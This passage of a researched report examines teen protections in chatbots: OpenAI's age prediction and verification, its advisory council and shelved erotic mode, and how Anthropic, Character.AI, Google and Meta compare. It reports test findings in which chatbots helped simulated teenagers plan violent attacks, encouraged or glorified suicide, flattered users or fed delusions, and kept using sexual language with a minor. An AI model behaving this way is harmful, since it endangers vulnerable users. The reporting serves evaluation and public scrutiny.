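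Suppose 70 million of the 100 million minors give their true age and 30 million don't. If the system misses 12% of the 30 million, 3.6 million minors get the adult version. But if it misses 12% of all minors, and every miss is among the 30 million, then 12 million get the adult version, which is 40% of the minors the system was built to find.

The effect on adults is even less certain, because OpenAI has not published how many of them it wrongly restricts. The next table gives a hypothetical example with 100 million minors and 700 million adults, roughly ChatGPT's weekly audience when the rollout began. The 12% rate comes from the Journal's report, and the other rates are invented.

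| Hypothetical threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12%, or 12 million | 2%, or 14 million |
| Stricter | 6%, or 6 million | 5%, or 35 million |
| Strictest | 2%, or 2 million | 15%, or 105 million |

In this example, moving from the lenient threshold to the stricter one protects 6 million more minors and restricts 21 million more adults, or 3.5 adults for each minor. Moving to the strictest threshold restricts 17.5 more adults for each additional minor it protects, and the teen version would then have more adults than minors. The ratio rises because the last minors the system catches are the ones who look most like adults, such as a 17-year-old with a job and an old account. The system can't catch them without also catching many 19-year-olds.

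These ratios have to be weighed against how bad each error is. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version loses access to some content and may have to send a selfie to get it back. A minor wrongly placed in the adult version loses the default limits on sexual and violent role-play and may see advertisements, which OpenAI keeps off teen accounts. If the minor's account is linked to a parent's, the error could also end the parent's safety alerts. On this view, restricting three or four adults to protect one minor is reasonable, but restricting 17 is harder to defend.

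OpenAI will also hear much more about adults mistaken for minors than about minors mistaken for adults. Adults complain when the system restricts them, as they did during the rollout, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Teenagers with unrestricted accounts have no reason to report the mistake, and their parents may not know about it. A company that adjusted its threshold in response to complaints would gradually make it more lenient.

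### The autumn 2026 test

OpenAI's January announcement and help page do not give an error rate, and the Journal's figure appears to be the latest one public. The best outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested age prediction as part of its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens.

The institute registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and had testers pose as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing rides from their parents. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said outright that they were 13 and it mentioned that age in its replies.

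The chatbot and the age classifier therefore seem to work largely separately. It makes sense not to reclassify an account because of one sentence, since adults write fiction, joke and ask questions on behalf of their children. But the evidence from these accounts was consistent for a week, and a parent who saw ChatGPT talking to their child as a 13-year-old would naturally assume that the protections for 13-year-olds were on.

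The test can't provide an error rate because it used only a handful of accounts, all of them in the San Francisco Bay Area and run by testers imitating children. Age prediction also relies on patterns over time, so it may need longer than a week. Still, if the system missed 12% of such accounts at random, it would miss three out of three only about once in 580 tries. Either it misses considerably more than 12% of new accounts, or it hadn't begun to assess these.

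Both explanations are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise about incomplete information. The company knows least about new accounts, so a cautious default would put new users in the teen version until it knew more. In the test, entering an adult date of birth was apparently enough to avoid the teen version. The institute has asked OpenAI to clarify which accounts it runs age prediction on and how quickly the protections should start.

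In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) wrote on the institute's behalf that seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. He wants OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before giving anyone access. The institute had pointed out in August that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the company detects teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI has much less history to go on for those users.

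### Faces and identity documents

Some software estimates age from a photograph of a face, without needing weeks of data on a user's behaviour. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six such programs. On one set of visa photographs, the average error was about three years, down from more than four in 2014. That is impressive for a single photograph, but predicting which users are under 18 requires distinguishing a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

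Suppose a program's age estimates have errors that follow a bell curve, with an average size of three years. If it accepted everyone who looked 18 or older, it would pass about 40% of people who had just turned 17. With a cut-off of 25, it would pass about 2% of them but turn away about 90% of 20-year-olds, who would then need another way to prove their age. Real programs may do better with teenagers than this. OpenAI's help page does not give Persona's error rate or the cut-off it uses.

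An identity document avoids this problem because it has a date of birth on it, which gives an exact age if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. When Persona asks for both a document and a selfie, it checks that the selfie matches the document's photograph. The help page has no figures for how often this check fails, so the accuracy of document checks in ChatGPT is unknown, though they should distinguish 17 from 18 far better than either kind of estimate.

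| | Predicting age from behaviour | Estimating age from a face | Checking an identity document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on accuracy | About 12% of minors missed at one point, and none of several test accounts recognised within a week | Average error of about three years in a government test of other programs | Exact if the document is genuine and the user's own, but no published failure rate |
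| Privacy cost | Continuing analysis of habits and topics, for everyone who hasn't verified their age | An image of the face goes to an outside company | Full name, date of birth and photograph go to an outside company |
| Ease of evasion | Easy, judging by the institute's test | Harder, because the photograph has to be live | Hardest, especially with a matching selfie |
| Who is wrongly excluded | Adults whose habits resemble a teenager's | Adults who look young | Adults without a suitable document |

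OpenAI applies the cheapest and least accurate method to everyone and reserves the intrusive ones for people who object to the result. This spares most adults from having to prove their age. The weakness is that an adult placed in the teen version can ask for verification, but a minor placed in the adult version normally never goes through it, so even accurate verification leaves that error uncorrected.

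### The privacy objection

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose laws that require age checks online. They argue that the checks make adults give up their anonymity to read or speak freely, exclude people without documents, and create collections of sensitive data that thieves can steal. In October 2025, for example, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the documents to review appeals about users' ages.

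OpenAI's arrangement with Persona limits this danger. According to the help page, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age. Users may also cover the number on their document. But TechRadar reported that some adults misclassified as minors still objected to giving up personal information to correct the system's mistake. A breach within those seven days could also do harm, particularly because Persona handles checks for a service as large as ChatGPT.

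Age prediction doesn't require documents, but it raises a privacy concern. OpenAI infers users' ages from when they talk to ChatGPT and what they talk about, and many of them talk about things they wouldn't discuss with anyone else. According to OpenAI's help page, users with eligible accounts can opt out by verifying their age with another company, Persona, which involves sending it a selfie or a passport.

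Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* went further, arguing that if OpenAI could predict ages, it had already analysed its users' data and probably knew how old they were, yet had been willing to show minors anything. This goes too far, because having data that could reveal someone's age isn't the same as having inferred it, and OpenAI was already restricting content for users who gave an age under 18. The criticism is fairer for teenagers who gave a false age, because OpenAI had much of the relevant data for years before using it to protect them.

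Child-safety groups mostly object that OpenAI does too little to check users' ages. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants the company to treat all users as minors unless it has verified that they are adults. The institute also wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT for now, so the two demands together would shut out adults who refuse to verify their age, at least for a while. If half of ChatGPT's 700 million adult users had agreed to a check in January, Persona or its competitors would have had to process 350 million faces or documents.

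Much of the disagreement is about who should act when OpenAI doesn't know someone's age. The institute would put that burden on adults, whereas under the current system an adult has to act only if OpenAI's estimate is wrong. From 2027, California's age signal from phones and computers may make the choice less stark by giving OpenAI an age bracket without a document or analysis of chats. But the signal will be only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the device.

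## The Expert Council and the dispute over erotic chats

OpenAI wanted to distinguish teenagers from adults partly so that it could give adults more freedom. On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced that adults would be allowed to have erotic conversations, a feature that became known as adult mode. A few hours earlier, the company had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, eight outside specialists who would advise it on how its products affect people. By the end of January 2026, every member of the council reportedly opposed adult mode, but OpenAI still planned to launch it.

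### The council's members and remit

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the eight founding members:

| Member | Affiliation in October 2025 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and children's cognitive and emotional development |
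| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Computational research on online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College and Arcade Therapeutics | Digital games for mental health |
| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | Digital platforms as a support for mental health |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University | Technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | Video games, social media and wellbeing |
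| Robert Ross | Formerly of The California Endowment, a health foundation | Paediatrics and public health |

Most of the council's members study how screens, games and apps affect people, especially the young. Ross and Johansen were the only physicians. According to Times of AI, Johansen founded Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic.

According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council's members advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for all ages. OpenAI promised them regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how a model should behave in sensitive situations. The first session took place in person the week before the announcement. Some of the early discussion covered what wellbeing consists of and how ChatGPT might improve it.

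OpenAI had been consulting many of the members informally for months. While developing parental controls, it had individual members help decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. They also influenced the tone of those messages, which OpenAI wanted to sound caring to both the teenager and the family.

The council did influence the product, but only in how OpenAI carried out something it had already decided to do. OpenAI did not give the council a vote on whether to launch anything. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote, accepting the blame for bad decisions but also leaving itself free to ignore the council's advice.

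### The missing suicide-prevention specialist

OpenAI formed the council seven weeks after the Raines sued over their son's suicide, yet none of its eight members specialised in suicide prevention. Ars Technica pointed this out immediately, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025). A month earlier, more than forty experts had urged the company to involve people with suicide prevention experience.

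OpenAI answered that it also works with policymakers and with its Global Physician Network, whose clinicians cover psychiatry, psychology, paediatrics and crisis intervention. This is a fair answer about ChatGPT's replies, which clinicians from the network helped to define and grade. But OpenAI has the clinicians work on the model's behaviour and policies, while the council advises on the broader approach. A suicide-prevention specialist in the network could correct a dangerous reply without getting a chance to comment on a planned product.

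The Jed Foundation, an American youth suicide prevention charity, has described what it thinks such expertise would add. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, it asks companies to build in short safety-planning exercises, encouragement to confide in someone, and a reset when a conversation drifts into risk. It also wants every warning sign to lead to a crisis line or a trained person, and criticises chatbots that simply shut a user out. The reset is particularly relevant to ChatGPT, whose safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

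### Altman's announcement

OpenAI had been considering sexual content since at least 2024, when it hinted at the possibility in its Model Spec. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI told Mashable at the time that it had no intention of creating AI-generated pornography. Adult mode would have stayed just within that statement because it covered only text, without erotic images, voice or video. A spokesperson later described it as smut rather than pornography.

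TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax the restrictions'* quotes Altman as arguing that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He wrote that the company had since mitigated the serious mental health issues and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He planned to start in December.

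Altman wrote this eleven days after OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in crisis. That update reduced bad answers but didn't eliminate them, so "mitigated" was accurate only if it meant "reduced". OpenAI had trained its models to avoid erotic conversations, and it published nothing on how such conversations with the model would affect users.

The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that he had not told his staff the post was coming and that some were frustrated by it. So it seems unlikely that anyone had consulted the council, which had met once.

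The case for adult mode is reasonable. Erotic fiction is legal, and adults buy a great deal of it. Competitors were already offering similar products, such as xAI's flirtatious companion Ani. The usual reply is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, adapts to its user's feelings, and that it is available every night.

Two findings partly support that reply. Moore and colleagues found that romantic conversations ran longer, and participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became more attached to warmer chatbots. Neither study tested erotic chats as a product, so in October 2025 OpenAI had little evidence either that adult mode would be safe or that it would do harm.

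### What the council told OpenAI in January

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council on its progress, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in an unhealthy way, and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway.

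All this comes from the Journal's reporting, which The Decoder and Engadget summarised, so their accounts do not corroborate each other. The Decoder wrote at one point that the members voted, and elsewhere only that they pushed back. According to Gizmodo, an earlier Journal report described an even milder response, in which the council asked OpenAI to reconsider the release.

The two objections called for different remedies. OpenAI could have made it much harder for minors to use adult mode by requiring an identity document from all its users. They would have given up some privacy, and the audience would probably have shrunk, but the company already had a contractor that checks documents. No age check would have helped with emotional dependence, because the adults OpenAI was building the feature for were also at risk.

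Some OpenAI employees had similar worries. According to the Journal, they warned that users might chat compulsively, drift towards more extreme material, or let erotic chats replace real relationships.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president, after she had taken a leave of absence. Her product policy team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people may use the company's products. OpenAI told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. "The allegation that I discriminated against ..." she told the Journal. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

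Before her dismissal, Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak and that it could not adequately keep adult material away from teenagers, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the fact that OpenAI dismissed her after she objected is not evidence of why it did so.

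### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

At the start of March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode without setting a new date. It said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, but that adult mode was still coming. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about a product.

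The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) set out several reasons given by the Financial Times' sources, one of them technical. OpenAI had spent years training its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they trained on data that included sexual material, the models also generated scenarios involving illegal acts, which the engineers struggled to filter out. The Journal had reported the same difficulty with blocking non-consensual scenarios and child abuse material.

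Age prediction was another obstacle. OpenAI was relying on it to keep minors out, but it misclassified roughly one user in ten. OpenAI was partly responsible for this problem, because the error rate mattered so much as a result of its choice to estimate ages instead of demanding documents.

Some OpenAI staff also raised an objection that better filters would not have resolved. They could not see how erotic chats served the company's mission of building artificial general intelligence that benefits humanity, or why engineers should spend their time on them.

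Investors questioned whether the expected revenue justified the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors saw "relatively small upside" in the product, whereas Altman had reportedly suggested that it would increase growth and revenue. In The Next Web's own judgement, this objection may have been the decisive one, and the timing gives that view some support. In the same week, OpenAI discontinued its video generator, Sora, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Investors reportedly preferred a "super app" for business that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants. OpenAI had also just told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business.

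The remaining reason was the advisers' warning about emotional attachment, but the reports don't show how much the council influenced the decision. Its unanimous opposition wasn't enough to stop OpenAI in January. The company kept working on adult mode for about two more months, so something else must have contributed. However, OpenAI's final explanation, that it needed to study emotional attachment, is very close to the council's first objection. The company may have come to agree with its advisers, or it may have found their argument a more dignified reason to give than low expected revenue.

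The council's advice may also have had an indirect effect, mostly because somebody leaked it. The Journal published the council's warning in March, the month OpenAI shelved the plan, and "sexy suicide coach" is the kind of phrase that worries an investor who is already thinking about reputation. It would have worried OpenAI's lawyers too, because if a user had died after months of erotic chats, the family could have tried to show a jury that the company's own advisers had unanimously predicted it.

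### Changes since the reversal

In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

By June 2026 OpenAI listed six council members, no longer including Johansen and Przybylski. Johansen had joined the company by August as head of mental health and well-being product policy. OpenAI has not explained Przybylski's absence. Ross, who began his career as a paediatrician, is the only physician among the six, so the council has less clinical experience than when critics first complained about it.

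Johansen may well have more influence as an employee. A head of policy attends the meetings where staff make decisions and can object to a plan before the chief executive announces it on X. But she now works for the company she used to advise, so she can no longer give it an outsider's opinion.

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with the American Psychological Association, which had already reviewed its principles for answering teenagers. The two had held a meeting earlier in the year with clinicians, researchers, educators and young people. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes what they plan to produce:

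- guidance for parents on healthy use and on when an adult should step in
- resources to help clinicians and school psychologists recognise and treat overreliance on AI
- further meetings with teenagers, families and professionals about where current support falls short

These are worth making, and a professional association can distribute them much more widely than eight advisers could. Most would help people cope with ChatGPT as it is. OpenAI wrote that the work could "over time" inform stronger safeguards, but did not commit to any particular change. It gave no financial terms and did not mention the Expert Council.

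### What would give the council more influence

The simplest way for advisers without a veto to make their advice harder to ignore is to publish it. OpenAI has allowed this before. AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025) reported that another advisory board OpenAI had convened published a report in July 2025 urging that a nonprofit keep control of the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* lists Ross among that board's members. Anyone could compare the board's recommendations with what OpenAI then did. For the Expert Council, OpenAI announced meetings but no reports, and the public knows the council's advice on adult mode only through the press.

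OpenAI introduced the members to the teams they would advise, but did not promise them usage figures or test results. Such data matters because a general warning that minors will get into erotic chats is easier to dismiss than an estimate of how many will. A member who knew how often age prediction failed could have given OpenAI a rough estimate. It is not publicly known whether anyone showed the council that failure rate in January.

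OpenAI has not disclosed whether it pays the members. Payment could make an adviser reluctant to offend the company, though an unpaid one may have little time to study its plans. Either way, the members still opposed a project that the chief executive had announced himself. The possibility of a later job at OpenAI can create a similar conflict, and the company has announced no rule about how soon it may hire a council member. There is no evidence that this affected Johansen's advice.

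The council is weakest on the last point, because OpenAI has not announced any duty to respond to the council. If the company had been required to answer any unanimous objection in writing before a launch, it would have had to explain in January why it expected adults not to become dependent on erotic chats. It would probably have discovered then that it lacked the research it said in March it needed.

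OpenAI has since drawn up rules of this kind for other outsiders. In November 2026 it began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models from inside the company. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover secure on-site workspaces, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI would need to adapt some of them for a council that discusses unreleased products, since it would not want competitors to read about its plans. Delaying publication would mostly solve this problem, and the assessors' protocols already provide for disclosure periods.

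## How Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI handled the same problem

OpenAI let teenagers stay on ChatGPT and built a version for them. Anthropic allows only adults to use its chatbot, Claude. Character.AI stopped letting minors chat freely with its characters in November 2025. Google offers Gemini even to children under 13 if a parent manages their account. Meta's internal rules allowed romantic chats with minors until a journalist obtained the rules, and the company later suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

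### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic requires everyone who opens a Claude.ai account to affirm that they are at least 18. If a user later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. When Anthropic described this system in December 2025, it was also developing a classifier to detect less obvious signs that a user is a minor.

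ChatGPT left testers in its adult version after they said they were 13, whereas Anthropic treats such a statement as grounds for checking the user's age. But Anthropic's rule against teenage users gives them a reason to hide their age, and a teenager who reveals it while in distress may lose the account. Anthropic gives up less revenue than its competitors by excluding teenagers, because it earns most of its revenue from businesses.

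Anthropic's Safeguards team is responsible for how Claude handles emotional conversations. Ryn Linthicum, the head of user well-being policy, leads a team that works on child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*. Those subjects are typical of trust and safety work at a social network. Linthicum has a master's degree in clinical psychology and used to lead TikTok's global policy team for mental health. Anthropic has also recruited people from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, who led model policy there.

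### Claude's crisis banner and test scores

Another classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts, and also flags fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources in their own country. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic's help page also mentions a free safety plan, which in clinical practice is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

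Under its published protocol, Anthropic has staff assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is when a warning arrives in other ways, such as a report from another user. The company has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is collecting advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

Anthropic published these scores for appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm:

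| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages that show a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models perform almost equally well on single messages. The differences appear only in conversations, and even Opus 4.5 failed in about one simulated conversation in seven. Anthropic ran the tests without Claude.ai's system prompt, so the product may do somewhat better.

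For the last test, Anthropic had a newer model continue real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes answered badly, treating the earlier replies as its own. This directly tests the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI admitted in August 2025. Opus 4.5 recovered far more often than Opus 4.1.

The results on sycophancy are harder to interpret. In simulated conversations, where one Claude model played the user and another graded the answers, the 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when they continued older conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 did so 16.5% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad answers, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic still concluded that all its models had significant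 room for improvement.

Anthropic attributed Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back. Testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus 4.5. All these scores are a year old, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

Teenagers can claim to be adults, so Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude in March with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude gave testers crisis resources, including a way to call or text 988 from the app, and maintained its response when they objected or changed the subject. Common Sense Media still advised teenagers not to use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support. It found that Claude could not reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer a teenager to someone else.

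### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban minors from open-ended chat, after several lawsuits, including the Garcia case. Fortune (2025) reported that the company immediately limited minors to two hours of such chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages before ending their access by 25 November.

To find minors who had claimed to be adults, Character.AI built a model that estimates age partly from the types of characters a user chooses, according to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Adults the model mistook for minors could prove their age through Persona, the contractor that OpenAI also uses.

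Minors kept access to the rest of the app, where they could make videos and streams with characters. Character.AI also added Stories, a visual format in which the user picks characters and chooses how the plot develops. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes Stories as an attempt to keep teenagers on the site. Choosing how a plot develops gives a lonely teenager much less opportunity to confide in a character. Parents can get reports on their child's activity and time on the platform, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

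In its lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that Character.AI removed only one feature, and alleges that Stories lets minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between bots. When Character.AI announced the ban, it said it wanted to give teenagers other ways to be creative.

It is not publicly known whether the ban reduced harm or how many teenagers moved to other chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, calls the company's enforcement of age limits weak and reports anecdotally that young people still get access.

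Teenagers disagree about such restrictions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, quotes one user who complained of losing an app that had helped with their mental health. Others wanted companies to block sexual material but leave emotional and creative uses alone. That would be a better solution if chatbots reliably obeyed the limit, but another user described a bot that kept using sexual language after they said they were underage.

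### The bankruptcy and the children's data

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer.

The ban probably wasn't the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company's revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while it spent about $10 million a month on computing power in 2025. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. State attorneys general say that minors hold 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts. If minors brought in a tenth of revenue, losing all of them would have cost the company about half a million dollars a month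 at its peak. Minors may have been unusually heavy users, but the company would have lost money even with them. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that 42 attorneys general moved in November to block the sale of Character.AI because of the sensitive data that children had shared. On 2 December Character.AI announced that a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories but no accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful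 Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

This exclusion protects only the minors Character.AI has identified. If a 14-year-old claimed to be an adult and the age model missed it, their chats will go to the new owner along with adults' chats.

### Gemini and supervised accounts

Google lets teenagers use Gemini from the age of 13. In May 2025 it began offering Gemini to younger children whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental-control service. Parents can switch Gemini off in Family Link, and Google promised not to train its models on these children's chats. It also warned parents that Gemini makes mistakes and might show content they don't want their children to see.

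These settings control whether a child can use Gemini. Google relies on stricter content rules for under-18s to control Gemini's answers. In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and teen versions "high risk" because they seemed to be the adult product with extra safety features rather than products designed for children. Google replied that it had specific safeguards for minors, but admitted that some of Gemini's answers weren't working as intended and said it had added protections.

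In 2025, Google also began estimating American users' ages from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. It has an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI here because many people have had a Google account for years before they first try a chatbot. It is unclear which team at Google has the final say over how Gemini answers children.

### Meta's rules on romantic chats

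On 14 August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called the examples in it erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

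According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Several teams therefore shared responsibility for model policy at Meta, and none of them removed the passages.

About two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romantic subjects with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources instead. This general ban on discussing suicide was much blunter than OpenAI's approach. Meta also limited teenagers to AI characters intended for education and creativity.

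In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics of conversation. In January 2026, before releasing the controls, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The suspension covered users who gave a teenager's birthday and those whom Meta's age-prediction technology flagged as likely teenagers. Like Character.AI, Meta chose to remove the feature before fixing it, but it left its general assistant, Meta AI, available to teenagers.

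### Chatbots and simulated attackers

That assistant did badly in a test of ten popular chatbots that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, published in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, showed signs of mental distress, and then asked about past violence, possible targets and weapons. Their 18 scenarios were based on real kinds of attack in the United States and Europe, such as school shootings and knife attacks.

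Eight of the ten chatbots tested were usually willing to help users plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity assisted in all its answers and Meta AI in 97%. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reported that Claude refused 68% of the time and Snapchat's My AI 54%. Only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

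Gizmodo cautioned that the study seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are enough to distinguish Claude from Perplexity, but the gap between Claude and My AI is less certain. Claude has no version for teenagers, so its result is for a product meant for adults.

Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. Google and OpenAI replied that they had introduced new models since the tests. The results do describe models from late 2025, and by the following summer ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had newer ones, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. Only repeating the same test could show whether these are. In November 2026 the Christchurch Call Foundation presented a benchmark for a related danger, that a chatbot might radicalise someone who comes to it with a grievance. It has tested 11 chatbots, according to Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone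 Toward Violence?*.

### Chatbots and simulated suicidal users

The best comparison of how chatbots respond to suicidal users is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers used a language model to play six people, from teenagers to an elderly person, at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. Each person had ten 20-turn conversations at each stage with each of eight chatbot set-ups, for a total of 960 conversations. The researchers tested the public products between May and July 2026, so the results include the effect of any safeguards the companies had built around their models.

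Another model, GPT-5.4, then looked for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs, discouraging professional care or helping the user towards suicide. It could count the same behaviour several times in one conversation.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful instances | Average harmful instances per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 58–95% | 12.0–17.4 |
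| Grok 4.3 | 65–100% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–43% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10–23% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10–23% | 1.4 |

The ranges cover different stages of the crisis and, in the first row, different apps and characters. The 10–23% range is for GPT-5.5 and Claude together. The Gemini average is calculated from the overall average of 5.0 for the four general chatbots.

Character.AI and Replika behaved harmfully at both stages, but they were much more likely to glorify suicide or help the user towards it when the user was planning it. Companion design can't fully explain this, because Grok is a general chatbot and did about as badly. GPT-5.5 and Claude still behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half their conversations, though these were mostly isolated instances.

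The teenage personas are awkward for Character.AI, which had banned minors from such chats months earlier. The researchers must have used accounts that the company treated as adults'. The chatbot did harm within twenty turns, which may be too few for an age model to identify a minor.

An OpenAI model graded the conversations, which could have favoured GPT-5.5, but Claude scored slightly better. The six outside experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the grader's decisions about particular conversations, which is a more serious limitation. The personas also reflect life in Singapore and sometimes use its colloquial English, which American models may handle less well. OpenAI has released several newer models, so the GPT-5.5 result is out of date.

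### Does it help to know that the user is a teenager?

Google, Meta and OpenAI all adjust their chatbots' answers for users they believe to be minors. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to tell a chatbot that the user is a minor. Twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, accessed through their developer interfaces. In some conversations the chatbot received only its default instructions, while in the others it also received the user's age and instructions to focus on safety and avoid encouraging emotional dependence.

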